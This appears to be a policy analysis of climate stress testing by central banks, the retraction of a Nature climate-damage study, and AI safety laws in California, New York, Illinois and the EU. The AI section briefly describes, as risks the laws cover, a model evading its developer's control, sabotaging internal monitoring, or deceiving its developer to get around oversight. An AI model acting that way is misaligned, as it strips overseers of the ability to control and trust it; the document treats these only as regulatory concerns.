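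They also point to poor data. Banks often did not know where a borrower's factories were, so they could not tell which ones might flood. The British results suggest that weak modelling mostly produced estimates that were too low. Insurers that adjusted their bought-in flood models to match the scenario typically projected much higher losses than those that did not. About one in ten of the 41 banks that made projections for the ECB had not included climate factors at all, so their estimates could hardly rise in response to a climate shock. A supervisor who knows that estimates tend to be too low can correct for this, as Bank of England staff did in their own estimates.

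Critics wanted the scenarios to describe a worse future, whether or not it was likely. Replying that scenarios are not forecasts doesn't answer them, because ordinary stress tests are not forecasts either. Supervisors make the recession in those tests severe to find out whether banks would survive it. The ECB partly agreed with the critics, describing the scenarios in its own report as "mild overall".

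### Harsher scenarios since 2022

Supervisors have since addressed several of these complaints. In May 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run to 2030. Only *Highway to Paris* describes a smooth transition. In *Sudden Wake-Up Call*, governments and investors abruptly turn against polluting industries in 2027 and cause financial instability. In *Disasters and Policy Stagnation*, combinations of heatwaves, droughts, wildfires, storms and floods strike different continents in 2026 and 2027. *Diverging Realities* combines the two kinds of risk, with rich countries cutting emissions while disasters elsewhere interrupt their supplies of critical raw materials.

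The modelling has changed too. Researchers first estimate output in more than 50 sectors, then inflation and interest rates, then each sector's default risk and borrowing costs. They feed the borrowing costs back into the first model and run it again, so that trouble in the financial system can reduce investment. The scenarios also give banks default probabilities by sector, which banks previously had to work out for themselves. However, a scenario that ends in 2030 cannot show slow damage such as rising seas, and the severity of its disasters does not correspond to any of the long-term warming paths.

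European authorities had already tried another solution in a one-off exercise on the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55% by 2030. The ECB and four other EU bodies wrote two adverse scenarios for it. In one, investors suddenly pull out of high-polluting industries in 2026. The other adds the recession from the EU's ordinary 2023 stress test, because the ECB's 2022 test had no such downturn. Neither scenario focuses on physical risk, so the exercise provides little information about floods or drought.

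Japan's authorities made a similar correction after a first pilot projected modest losses. For their second exercise in 2025, they assumed that companies would take three years to adapt to higher carbon prices and could pass less of the cost on to customers. The Bank of England has used NGFS scenarios to estimate possible losses on its own holdings, including government bonds.

The NGFS guide of November 2025 collects these lessons. It recommends fixed balance sheets for exercises of up to about five years and adjustable ones for ten years or more. It suggests a second round to check for problems such as every firm planning to leave the same industry. It also warns that the scenarios may miss tipping points and other extreme risks, and leaves users responsible for dealing with them. The guide is not binding, so a supervisor can still choose the mildest scenario in the set, and a bank that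 uses a published scenario can say it followed accepted practice.

### Lending and capital

Neither central bank raised capital requirements because of its 2022 results. The ECB fed its findings into its annual review of each bank, but only "in an indirect and qualitative way". The FSB found that most climate exercises had led to no change in the rules for individual firms or for the financial system. Many authorities wanted better loss estimates before acting. That is reasonable, but banks have less reason to invest in better estimates while the rules don't depend on them.

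Both central banks relied instead on supervisory expectations, which describe how a firm should manage a risk without setting a figure for capital. In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, told firms to build climate risk into their governance and risk management. It used the exercise to check each firm's progress. In its 2020 guide, the ECB went further on paper by expecting banks with material climate exposures to include them in their capital planning. Each euro area bank received an assessment of its abilities and a comparison with similar banks. This private feedback is probably the most useful product of the exercises, because a bank can learn from it which part of its analysis is weak, which it can hardly do from a published total.

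The effect on lending is harder to establish. British banks said they would lend less to oil, gas and mining companies and more to renewable energy, but they mostly described existing plans, which were much the same in all three scenarios. This suggests that they had not used the scenarios to choose their strategies. Most euro area banks also reported similar lending plans in all three thirty-year scenarios, and in 2022 only 20% of banks considered climate risk when granting loans, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test*. A majority described action to reduce transition risk across much of their corporate lending, but most had not tied future steps to concrete targets.

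These figures describe banks at the time of the tests, so they cannot show whether the tests changed lending later. The Bank of England reported that its exercise had prompted firms to improve their risk management, which is plausible, though it was judging its own project. A better check would compare later lending by the 41 euro area banks that projected losses with lending by the 63 that did not. That comparison would need care, because the ECB picked the 41 for already being more advanced.

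## Why severe warming looked harmless in the models

Both central banks projected small losses in their hot-house scenarios partly because of the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. British investors used similar formulas in their climate reports, and some reported that 3°C of warming would hurt their portfolios less than preventing it would. In November 2024 the NGFS switched to a formula that gave much larger losses. Thirteen months later, the three researchers who developed the new formula retracted the study it came from.

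### How a damage function works

The simplest common version multiplies the square of the temperature rise by a constant:

loss = a × T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. Economists choose the constant a so that the curve matches an estimate of the damage at some temperature. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, quotes an estimate that global output would fall by 2.1% at 3°C and 7.9% at 6°C. The 3°C figure gives a = 0.021 ÷ 9, or about 0.0023. At 6°C the formula then gives a loss of about 8.4%, close to the quoted 7.9%. Doubling the warming quadruples the loss, but the loss at 3°C is so small that the loss at 6°C is still fairly small.

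The 2.1% loss is also relative to a world without climate change, not to today's economy. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for 75 years, reaching 4.42 times its present size. A 2.1% loss would reduce that to 4.32 times. The world would reach any given level of income about a year late, and annual growth would be less than 0.03 percentage points lower.

Suppose a pension fund expects its investments to return 5% a year, and its adviser assumes that returns fall in line with economic growth. In the hot-house scenario, the return drops to 4.97%. Over 40 years, £100,000 would grow to £696,000 instead of £704,000. If the fund's climate report rounds annual effects to one decimal place, it will show the effect of 3°C of warming as 0.0%.

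The same adviser may estimate that a high carbon price would lower the value of the fund's oil and coal shares enough to reduce returns by 0.2 percentage points a year. A trustee comparing the two figures would conclude that the fund should worry about climate policy and hardly at all about climate change. The arithmetic is correct, but that conclusion follows from the 2.1%, which most trustees will never see.

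### What British investors published

Trust and colleagues collected results from major British investors' TCFD reports. Most of the results showed how each scenario would change annual returns up to about 2050 or 2060. One investor expected to lose 0.2 percentage points a year in both an orderly and a disorderly transition, but only 0.1 in a hot-house world. Another expected to lose 0.1 points in an orderly transition, 0.4 in a hot-house world and 0.5 in a disorderly transition. An investor that published ranges put its loss at more than 5% of the portfolio in the disorderly scenario and between 2% and 3.5% in the hot-house one. Three others gave no figures, citing the limits of current methods.

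Some investors did rank the hot-house scenario worst, with returns about one percentage point lower each year. Over 40 years, that would leave the portfolio about a third smaller than it would otherwise be, but even this loss looks minor when expressed as an annual figure.

The collection is small and anonymous, and the actuaries presented it as an illustration, so it shows that such results occur but not how common they are. All the investors also warned that their hot-house figures probably understated physical risk, possibly by a lot. Trustees therefore had a number that the fund itself did not trust, and no better one to use. Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser who endorsed the actuaries' report, said that few trustee boards had made significant changes to their investments because of scenario analysis. If the analysis shows effects of a tenth of a percentage point, boards have little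 reason to make such changes.

### What the formulas left out

Economists usually estimate damage by checking how output changed in past years, or in places, that were a little warmer than usual. The actuaries object that this method cannot capture anything that has not happened yet. They are most concerned about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change becomes irreversible, such as the Amazon rainforest dying back or West Antarctica losing its ice. The usual formulas also leave out rising seas, mass migration and conflict.

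These omissions matter more together. About two billion people rely on meltwater from Himalayan ice, according to Trust and colleagues, and hundreds of millions of them live in low-lying places that the sea may flood at high tide by 2050. Losing water for crops and losing land at the same time would probably do more harm than the two losses added together, because people could not rely on one to cope with losing the other. A formula whose only input is average global temperature cannot represent this added harm.

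Formulas also differ in how long they assume damage lasts. If a hotter climate lowers output by 0.5% but leaves later growth unchanged, output in 2100 is 0.5% lower than it would have been. If it instead takes 0.5 percentage points off growth every year, an economy that would have grown at 2% a year is about 31% smaller after 75 years than it would have been. Economists call the first a level effect and the second a growth effect. The two are hard to tell apart in historical data, because researchers need to follow an economy for many years after a hot year and separate the effect of the heat from everything else that happened.

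Trust and colleagues compare two functions for estimating economic losses from warming. One, by Kalkuhl and Wenz, assumes that warming affects the level of output, and the NGFS was using it at the time. The other, by Burke and Tanutama, assumes that warming also slows growth, and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics uses it in its model. For the same failed transition, the first gives a loss of 2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, while the second gives 10% and 63%. Neither includes tipping points. A fund could therefore increase its projected loss for 2100 about sixfold by switching to an adviser that uses the second function, even if it considered no new hazards.

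The actuaries make two further complaints that would matter less to the results. One is that the climate may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than modellers assume. The central estimate is 3°C of warming for a doubling of greenhouse gases, but the actuaries cite an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. That possibility is important, though putting 4.5°C into the formula above gives a loss of only 4.7%. The curve is so flat that even much more warming barely changes the losses in a pension fund's report.

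The other complaint is that investors usually take as their baseline an imaginary world with neither climate change nor an energy transition. The actuaries would prefer to use a successful transition to net zero, the best outcome still available. That would be more sensible, but it would not change the order of the results. The investor that expected to lose 0.1 points in a hot-house world and 0.2 in an orderly transition would then report that a hot-house world improved its returns by 0.1 points.

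### Starting from ruin

Trust and colleagues propose working backwards, as in a reverse stress test. An investor would assume that the world economy stops functioning at some temperature and draw an S-shaped curve that reaches a 100% loss there, rather than estimate how much damage each degree does. The loss at 3°C is then around 30% if total loss comes at 6°C, and about 80% if it comes at 4°C.

These numbers depend almost entirely on the chosen temperature of ruin, which is a judgement, so they are no better as evidence of what 3°C will cost. But trustees can at least discuss whether society could function at 5°C, perhaps with advice from a climate scientist, whereas few could say anything useful about whether the coefficient a should be 0.0023 or 0.023.

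The curve also does not identify the events that would lead to ruin, so the actuaries recommend adding written narratives that do. Their example begins with a loss of insurance, since some insurers' leaders have said that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C. Lenders then stop lending, businesses close, and governments lose the tax revenue they need to repay their bonds. A port company could use this narrative without a damage function by checking which of its loans require insurance and when they fall due.

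### The formula the NGFS adopted in 2024

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Earlier studies had mostly compared whole countries, but Kotz and his colleagues used data on regions within countries, about 20 per country on average. They looked at rainfall and day-to-day changes in temperature as well as annual average temperature. They also allowed weather in one year to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. The NGFS later described this as a middle way between level effects and growth effects.

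"The Economic Commitment of Climate Change" projected that average income would be 19% lower by the middle of the century than without further climate change, even if the world cut emissions drastically straight away. With high emissions, it projected that global output would be 62% lower by 2100.

That November the NGFS (2024) built the new damage function into the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* reports the resulting loss of global output as 15% by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 with 3°C. The simple formula would need a constant about 14 times as large as before to produce a 30% loss at 3°C. A loss of that size would reduce growth by an average of almost half a percentage point a year over 75 years.

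Even so, Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank that campaigns on climate risk, complained that the scenarios still assumed strong economic growth despite the warming. The new function also left out tipping points and sea-level rise. Its larger losses came from a different analysis of past data, so the actuaries' main objection still applied.

### The error in Uzbekistan's data

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. The first, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, showed that the results depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the estimated 62% loss by 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, but close to them once the critics removed Uzbekistan from the data.

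PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to Uzbekistan's data. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and were converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the country's own statistical agency. Where the two series met, output appeared to jump enormously in a single year. A statistical model linking weather to growth will tend to attribute a jump like that to the weather of the preceding years, and the ten-year memory made a chance match more likely.

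The second critique was about uncertainty, and it would apply even if every figure were right. Kotz and his colleagues had treated regions in the same country as separate pieces of evidence. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the part of each region's growth that the model could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 means they move in perfect step. A recession in France affects Brittany and Provence in the same year, so data from both add little more evidence than data from one.

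Correlation between regions can drastically reduce the amount of evidence. If 20 regions all have a correlation of 0.65 with each other, a simple average of them is equivalent to 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent observations. The calculation for a full regression is more complicated, but the problem is the same. The climate variables also explained little of the variation in growth. The model accounted for 25.5% of it without them and 29.1% with all of them, including ten years of delayed effects.

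Schötz reran the projections with the correlation included. In the original study, the damage from high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049. In the corrected version, that did not happen before 2100, and average annual temperature, the most important variable, no longer had a statistically significant effect. These data therefore cannot rule out that the pattern arose by chance, but they do not show that warming does no damage.

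### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of the criticism and published a revised analysis the same month. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates calculated across two data sources, added a control for long-term trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The table combines figures from PIK's questions and answers and its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

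| Estimate for the middle of the century | Original (April 2024) | Revised (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of global income, central estimate | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage, in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | About six times | About five times |

*Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, so the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the original mistake and thanks the critics by name.

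The central estimate hardly moved, which PIK presents as a sign that the main findings hold. The critics disagree. Removing Uzbekistan from the original model had cut the losses for 2100 by about two thirds, so it is surprising that correcting its data changed the losses for 2050 so little. The different dates may explain part of this. But the researchers changed the model at the same time as the data, and Hsiang told the *Washington Post* that scientists should not alter an experiment to get the answer they want. PIK replies that each change responded to an issue the critics had raised. It adds that the revised estimate stays within its uncertainty range when the researchers leave out Uzbekistan, though the range is so wide, from 6% to 31%, that this is a weak test.

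Schötz, who also works at PIK, told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the second problem. The researchers chose the 500 km limit because they found that correlation fell with distance. Schötz replied that regions are correlated because they belong to the same economy, however far apart they are. The critique's figures support him. Regions more than 1,000 km apart in the same country had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for closer ones, while regions less than 1,000 km apart in different countries averaged only 0.17. These figures come from the original model and the revised model may differ, but its range is probably still too narrow.

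### How the NGFS responded

When the critiques appeared in August 2025, the NGFS posted a notice telling users of its scenarios that the researchers had revised their work "with limited impacts on results". That was true of the central estimate but not of the range, whose lower end had fallen from 11% to 6%. A bank that uses scenarios to understand uncertainty would have wanted to know about that drop.

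After the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when interpreting and applying the results. The problem affected every long-term estimate that used the new damage function, including all results from the economic model NiGEM for physical risk and for physical and transition risk combined. The estimates of transition risk alone were mostly unaffected, as were the short-term scenarios and the older estimates of damage from acute events such as floods.

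The NGFS promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific committee to advise on them. Its publications list had no new long-term scenarios as of 23 October 2026, so users spent most of a year choosing between physical damage estimates that relied on a retracted study and older ones that the NGFS had replaced because it thought they were too low. PIK is also working on the update, as its *NGFS VI* describes, which is a good reason to have an independent committee.

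### The case that losses are still too low

Even after the retraction, climate scientists said that economic models understate the damage from warming, increasingly so as it approaches and passes 2°C. Jesse Abrams and two colleagues consulted 68 climate scientists from 12 countries through surveys and workshops for *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published in February 2026.

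The scientists' reasons overlap with the actuaries'. Most models assume that the economy keeps growing, only a little more slowly, while the scientists expect disruption to trade, finance and migration to undermine growth. The models also use global average temperatures, although heatwaves, floods and droughts cause most of the damage and may hardly affect that average. GDP is also a poor measure of harm, because rebuilding a flooded town adds to it and the deaths in the flood scarcely reduce it.

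Faith Ward, who is responsible for sustainable investment at Brunel Pension Partnership, described the same problem for investors. She said the risk tools available to pension funds estimate damages "in fractions of a percent". The 2.1% formula produces figures of that kind.

The survey is good evidence of what this group of scientists thinks, but it does not measure economic losses. Climate scientists know more than economists about how droughts and heatwaves will change, but generally less about how farmers, companies and governments will adapt, and the losses depend on both. The survey is also not fully independent of the actuaries' report. The University of Exeter worked on both, and Steve Keen, an economist whose analysis contributed to the actuaries' S-shaped curves, gave a supporting quote for the survey's launch.

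Abrams and colleagues' main recommendation is that supervisors stop trying to price climate risk precisely and instead check whether the financial system could survive extreme outcomes. They also advise against presenting a single best estimate. The main recommendation does not depend on the scientists being right about the size of the damage.

### The case that losses were too high

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often criticised how climate researchers use extreme scenarios, argues in *Too Big to Fail* (August 2025) that the new damage function exaggerated the losses and that both *Nature* and the NGFS were slow to act. His essay draws on work by Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Those banks have an interest in lower loss estimates, because higher ones could lead to tougher capital rules, but Hopper's argument is specific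 enough to judge on its merits.

Hopper looked at how Kotz and his colleagues arrived at such large numbers. In their model, a change in temperature affects growth in the same year and in later years, for up to ten years, and the total damage is the sum of these effects. The change did as much harm seven years later as in the year it happened, although one would expect the effect to shrink each year as businesses recover. An effect of 0.3% adds up to 3% if it stays the same for ten years, but to only about 0.6% if it halves every year. Hopper argued that such a strange result needed very strong statistical support, and found almost none. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had also found the results hard to believe before publication.

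The same statistical procedure could easily have produced much lower loss estimates. Hopper wrote that these "should not be taken seriously either" and did not conclude that the true losses are small. The analysis cites a study that tried 800 plausible versions of the damage function and got results ranging from large economic gains to large losses.

Pielke also objects that the projections for 2100 used RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions that he calls implausibly extreme. The closest scenario in the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports reaches 4.2°C by 2100. Trust and colleagues cite a survey in which RCP8.5 was among the scenarios that financial firms used most often for physical risk. They also say that the world's emissions are in line with RCP8.5, so they and Pielke disagree about the facts as well as about how to handle them.

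The objection is strong against the 62% loss, which is projected under high emissions. It is much weaker against the 19% loss, because the paper's high- and low-emissions projections barely differ before mid-century. It does not apply to the NGFS's Current Policies scenario, in which warming reaches 3°C.

A very high pathway can still be useful if its users treat it as an extreme. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), which sets out the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, keeps a group with high levels of climate change to explore high-end risks and ties a separate, medium group to current policy. A bank that follows this division can test itself against severe warming without presenting it to shareholders as the expected outcome.

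The NGFS published the scenarios on 5 November 2024, the day before *Nature* added a warning about the paper's reliability, so Pielke's complaint about timing is only partly right. He says that the NGFS announced its new damage function two days after the warning. The NGFS's later delay is harder to excuse. Hopper published a critique that December, and the NGFS did not add a notice until the following August. Hopper says that a researcher can confirm the Uzbek problem in about a day by removing Uzbekistan and rerunning the public code.

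### A position in between

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* accepts the criticisms of the paper but denies that they discredit the field. The institute, part of a French business school, has made its own projections from different data, without the Uzbek error, and says they agree with those of Kotz and his colleagues in direction and order of magnitude. It also says that the true cost is uncertain and that tipping points, which this kind of research generally excludes, could make it much higher.

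This summary is reasonable, but the estimates agree only loosely. Losses of 6% and 31% are both within roughly a factor of three of 17%, but the difference would matter to a bank that planned for one and suffered the other. EDHEC argues more convincingly that the episode is no reason to dismiss climate damage. Hsiang, one of the critics who found the Uzbek problem, had co-written an influential 2015 paper that also projected large losses from warming.

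Hopper's argument and the actuaries' are compatible, although they point in opposite directions. Hopper argues that past data cannot show how long the damage from a hot year lasts, while the actuaries argue that it cannot include events that have never happened. If both are right, as seems likely, nobody can work out the cost of 3°C from historical growth figures, and the old estimate of 2.1% deserves no more trust than the retracted 62%. Supervisors can still run stress tests, which do not need the most probable loss. The problem is bigger for a pension fund that has to publish a figure and knows that readers will take it as a prediction.

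### The same error everywhere

The NGFS has 147 member central banks and supervisors, and many financial firms start from its scenarios, so a mistake in its damage function affects all of them at once, whereas a mistake in one company's climate report mostly harms that company. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada as users of the second version of the scenarios, which had an older damage function with low losses. The British and European results therefore corroborate each other less than they seem to.

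The 2024 function spread just as quickly. Ortec Finance, which sells climate scenario software to financial institutions, included it in an update that raised projected mid-century physical damage by two to four times. Pielke reports that the World Bank, the OECD and the budget offices of the United States and Britain also used the paper. Part of the increase in Ortec's projections came from how a few years of Uzbekistan's economic output were entered in the paper's data, but a client that saw its risk triple would have had good reason to attribute the change to new conditions in the world, or at least to advances in climate science.

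Averaging estimates from many banks doesn't reduce an error they all share. If 100 banks each used their own damage function, and each was wrong by around 50% in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel out and the average would be wrong by only about 5%. If all 100 use the same function and it is wrong by 50%, the average is also wrong by 50%, but it looks more reliable because the banks agree.

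Trust and colleagues had warned about this in 2023, though the error they feared then was in the other direction. They said that firms might hide behind the NGFS's thinking instead of developing their own, especially because running the official scenarios took so much effort that managers had little time to ask what the results meant. The NGFS disclaims responsibility for any use of its scenarios and says that firms must design their own risk management. The firm and the NGFS can therefore each hold the other responsible when neither has checked the formula.

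Supervisors need common scenarios so that they can compare banks' answers. Sharing also made the error easier to find. The data and code were public, so outsiders found it within months, and they would have had much more trouble finding it in a consultant's private model. Supervisors could have every bank work through the same 3°C future using at least two damage functions that make different assumptions about how long damage lasts. For the failed transition that Trust and colleagues describe, a bank would then have to report what happens if the world loses 10% of its output by 2100 and what happens if it loses 63%. Its board would see how much the answer depends on an assumption that nobody can yet confirm.

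## What AI laws already require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report what they found when assessing each new model. None of these states requires developers to describe a particular future scenario. The European Union comes closer to climate law, because developers that sign its code of practice must write scenarios for every severe risk they identify. However, the main reader of these scenarios is a regulator. Nobody gives AI developers a reference scenario to work through, as central banks give lenders.

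### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes it as "a very light-touch approach".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model before selling anything would be exempt from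 most of them.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer may have released the model, used it internally or merely stored it. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

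- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious harms. It would probably not cover an attack on a power grid if a criminal gang closely directed the model, because humans would be supervising it. Nor would it cover a million small frauds, unless they counted as a single incident. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

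Under SB 53, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law covers risks that the company creates rather than risks to the company, so it avoids the main problem with copying IFRS S2 unchanged.

### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also explain how the developer manages risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

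California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the state sets no particular standards for what the developer promises. This rewards vague promises, because a developer that promises only to "consider further safeguards where appropriate" can hardly break its promise. Outsiders can tell whether a developer has kept a more specific promise, such as not to release any model that scores above 70 on a biological weapons test.

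Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. Developers can include all this in the system card, a technical document that many already publish with new models.

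Illinois's law contains almost the same clause. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reads the Illinois version as requiring developers to carry out the assessments, because a developer has to report both the assessments its framework calls for and their results. The same reading would make sense in California, but the developer still decides which assessments the framework calls for, because it writes the framework.

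### What California learns in private

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, for example to write software or help with research. A model that sabotaged the monitoring on its developer's computers could cause harm without reaching a customer. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the agency about.

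The law sets a timetable for sending summaries but not for making assessments. A developer that made no assessments in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to send, although it would still have to keep any commitments it had made in its framework about internal use.

The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Confidentiality should make developers more candid, but only if the agency uses what it receives. The law requires the agency to review reports of safety incidents and publish anonymised totals each year, but not to review the internal-use summaries, reply to them or publish anything about them. European bank supervisors gave each bank an assessment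 of its climate work and a comparison with similar banks, but SB 53 does not provide for comparable feedback.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they have caused harm. The only near miss that developers must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

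### Redactions, honest mistakes and fines

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions are clearly necessary, because a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build it. But readers cannot tell whether a developer removed information because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

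SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception gives developers some of the protection that directors in New Zealand wanted for statements about the 2050s. A developer is unlikely to be fined for a careful estimate that turns out to be wrong, but could be fined for claiming to have run a test it never ran.

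The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so bad publicity would probably worry most developers more.

### Why a capability test is not a scenario

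A developer can comply with SB 53 without doing any scenario analysis. The closest requirement is that developers explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but a capability is only one part of a scenario.

If tests show that a model can break into the control systems of water treatment plants, a scenario would then describe how the model might come to do this unsupervised, which safeguards would have to fail, how many plants have the same weakness, and how long their operators would take to notice. Working through those steps might show that slow detection is the greatest danger, which no test of the model alone could reveal. The developer might then warn the plants' operators before release, instead of only adding another filter to the model.

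SB 53 also does not require developers to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, look a set number of years ahead, or consider how several companies' models might cause harm together. One argument for this restraint is that tests a developer has already run give the state something definite to check. Another is that a duty to report those tests is easier to defend against the free-speech objections that stopped SB 261.

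### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her accompanying memorandum, she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the Act close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million, instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million, instead of $30 million.

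New York defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each framework topic, whereas California's SB 53 requires it only to describe its approach. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they need the state's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Officials may pass those summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow.

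The most important difference for scenario analysis is the power to make further rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the regime, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are modest, such as information after an incident, but the list is not exhaustive. The office could perhaps use this power to require scenario analyses without a new Act, though a developer would probably argue that the legislature never intended so large an addition. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so the office may have colleagues with experience of stress tests.

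### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). California's legislators had also removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

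Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the framework and reporting rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

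The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report on its website. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version, so they may know less than the auditor about a serious problem.

The audit covers procedures. Suppose a developer's framework requires a biological weapons test before each release and forbids release if the model scores above 70. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded a score of 65 and had the right managers approve the release. The auditor would not have to assess whether the test was a good one or whether 70 was a safe limit. As METR points out, the Act does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

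New Zealand's experience suggests both the value and the limits of such an audit. Its regulator read published climate statements without asking for the records behind them, so it could not tell whether a well-written scenario section reflected real work. An Illinois auditor will see the developer's records and could discover that it had skipped its own assessment or written it up after the release. But the most informative finding in New Zealand came from a climate scientist who noticed that organisations had used the wrong data for the hazard. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its procedures could miss a similar error in AI, such as a test that fails to draw out what a model can do.

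The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the audit's results helps, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

### Scenarios in the European code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The usual threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

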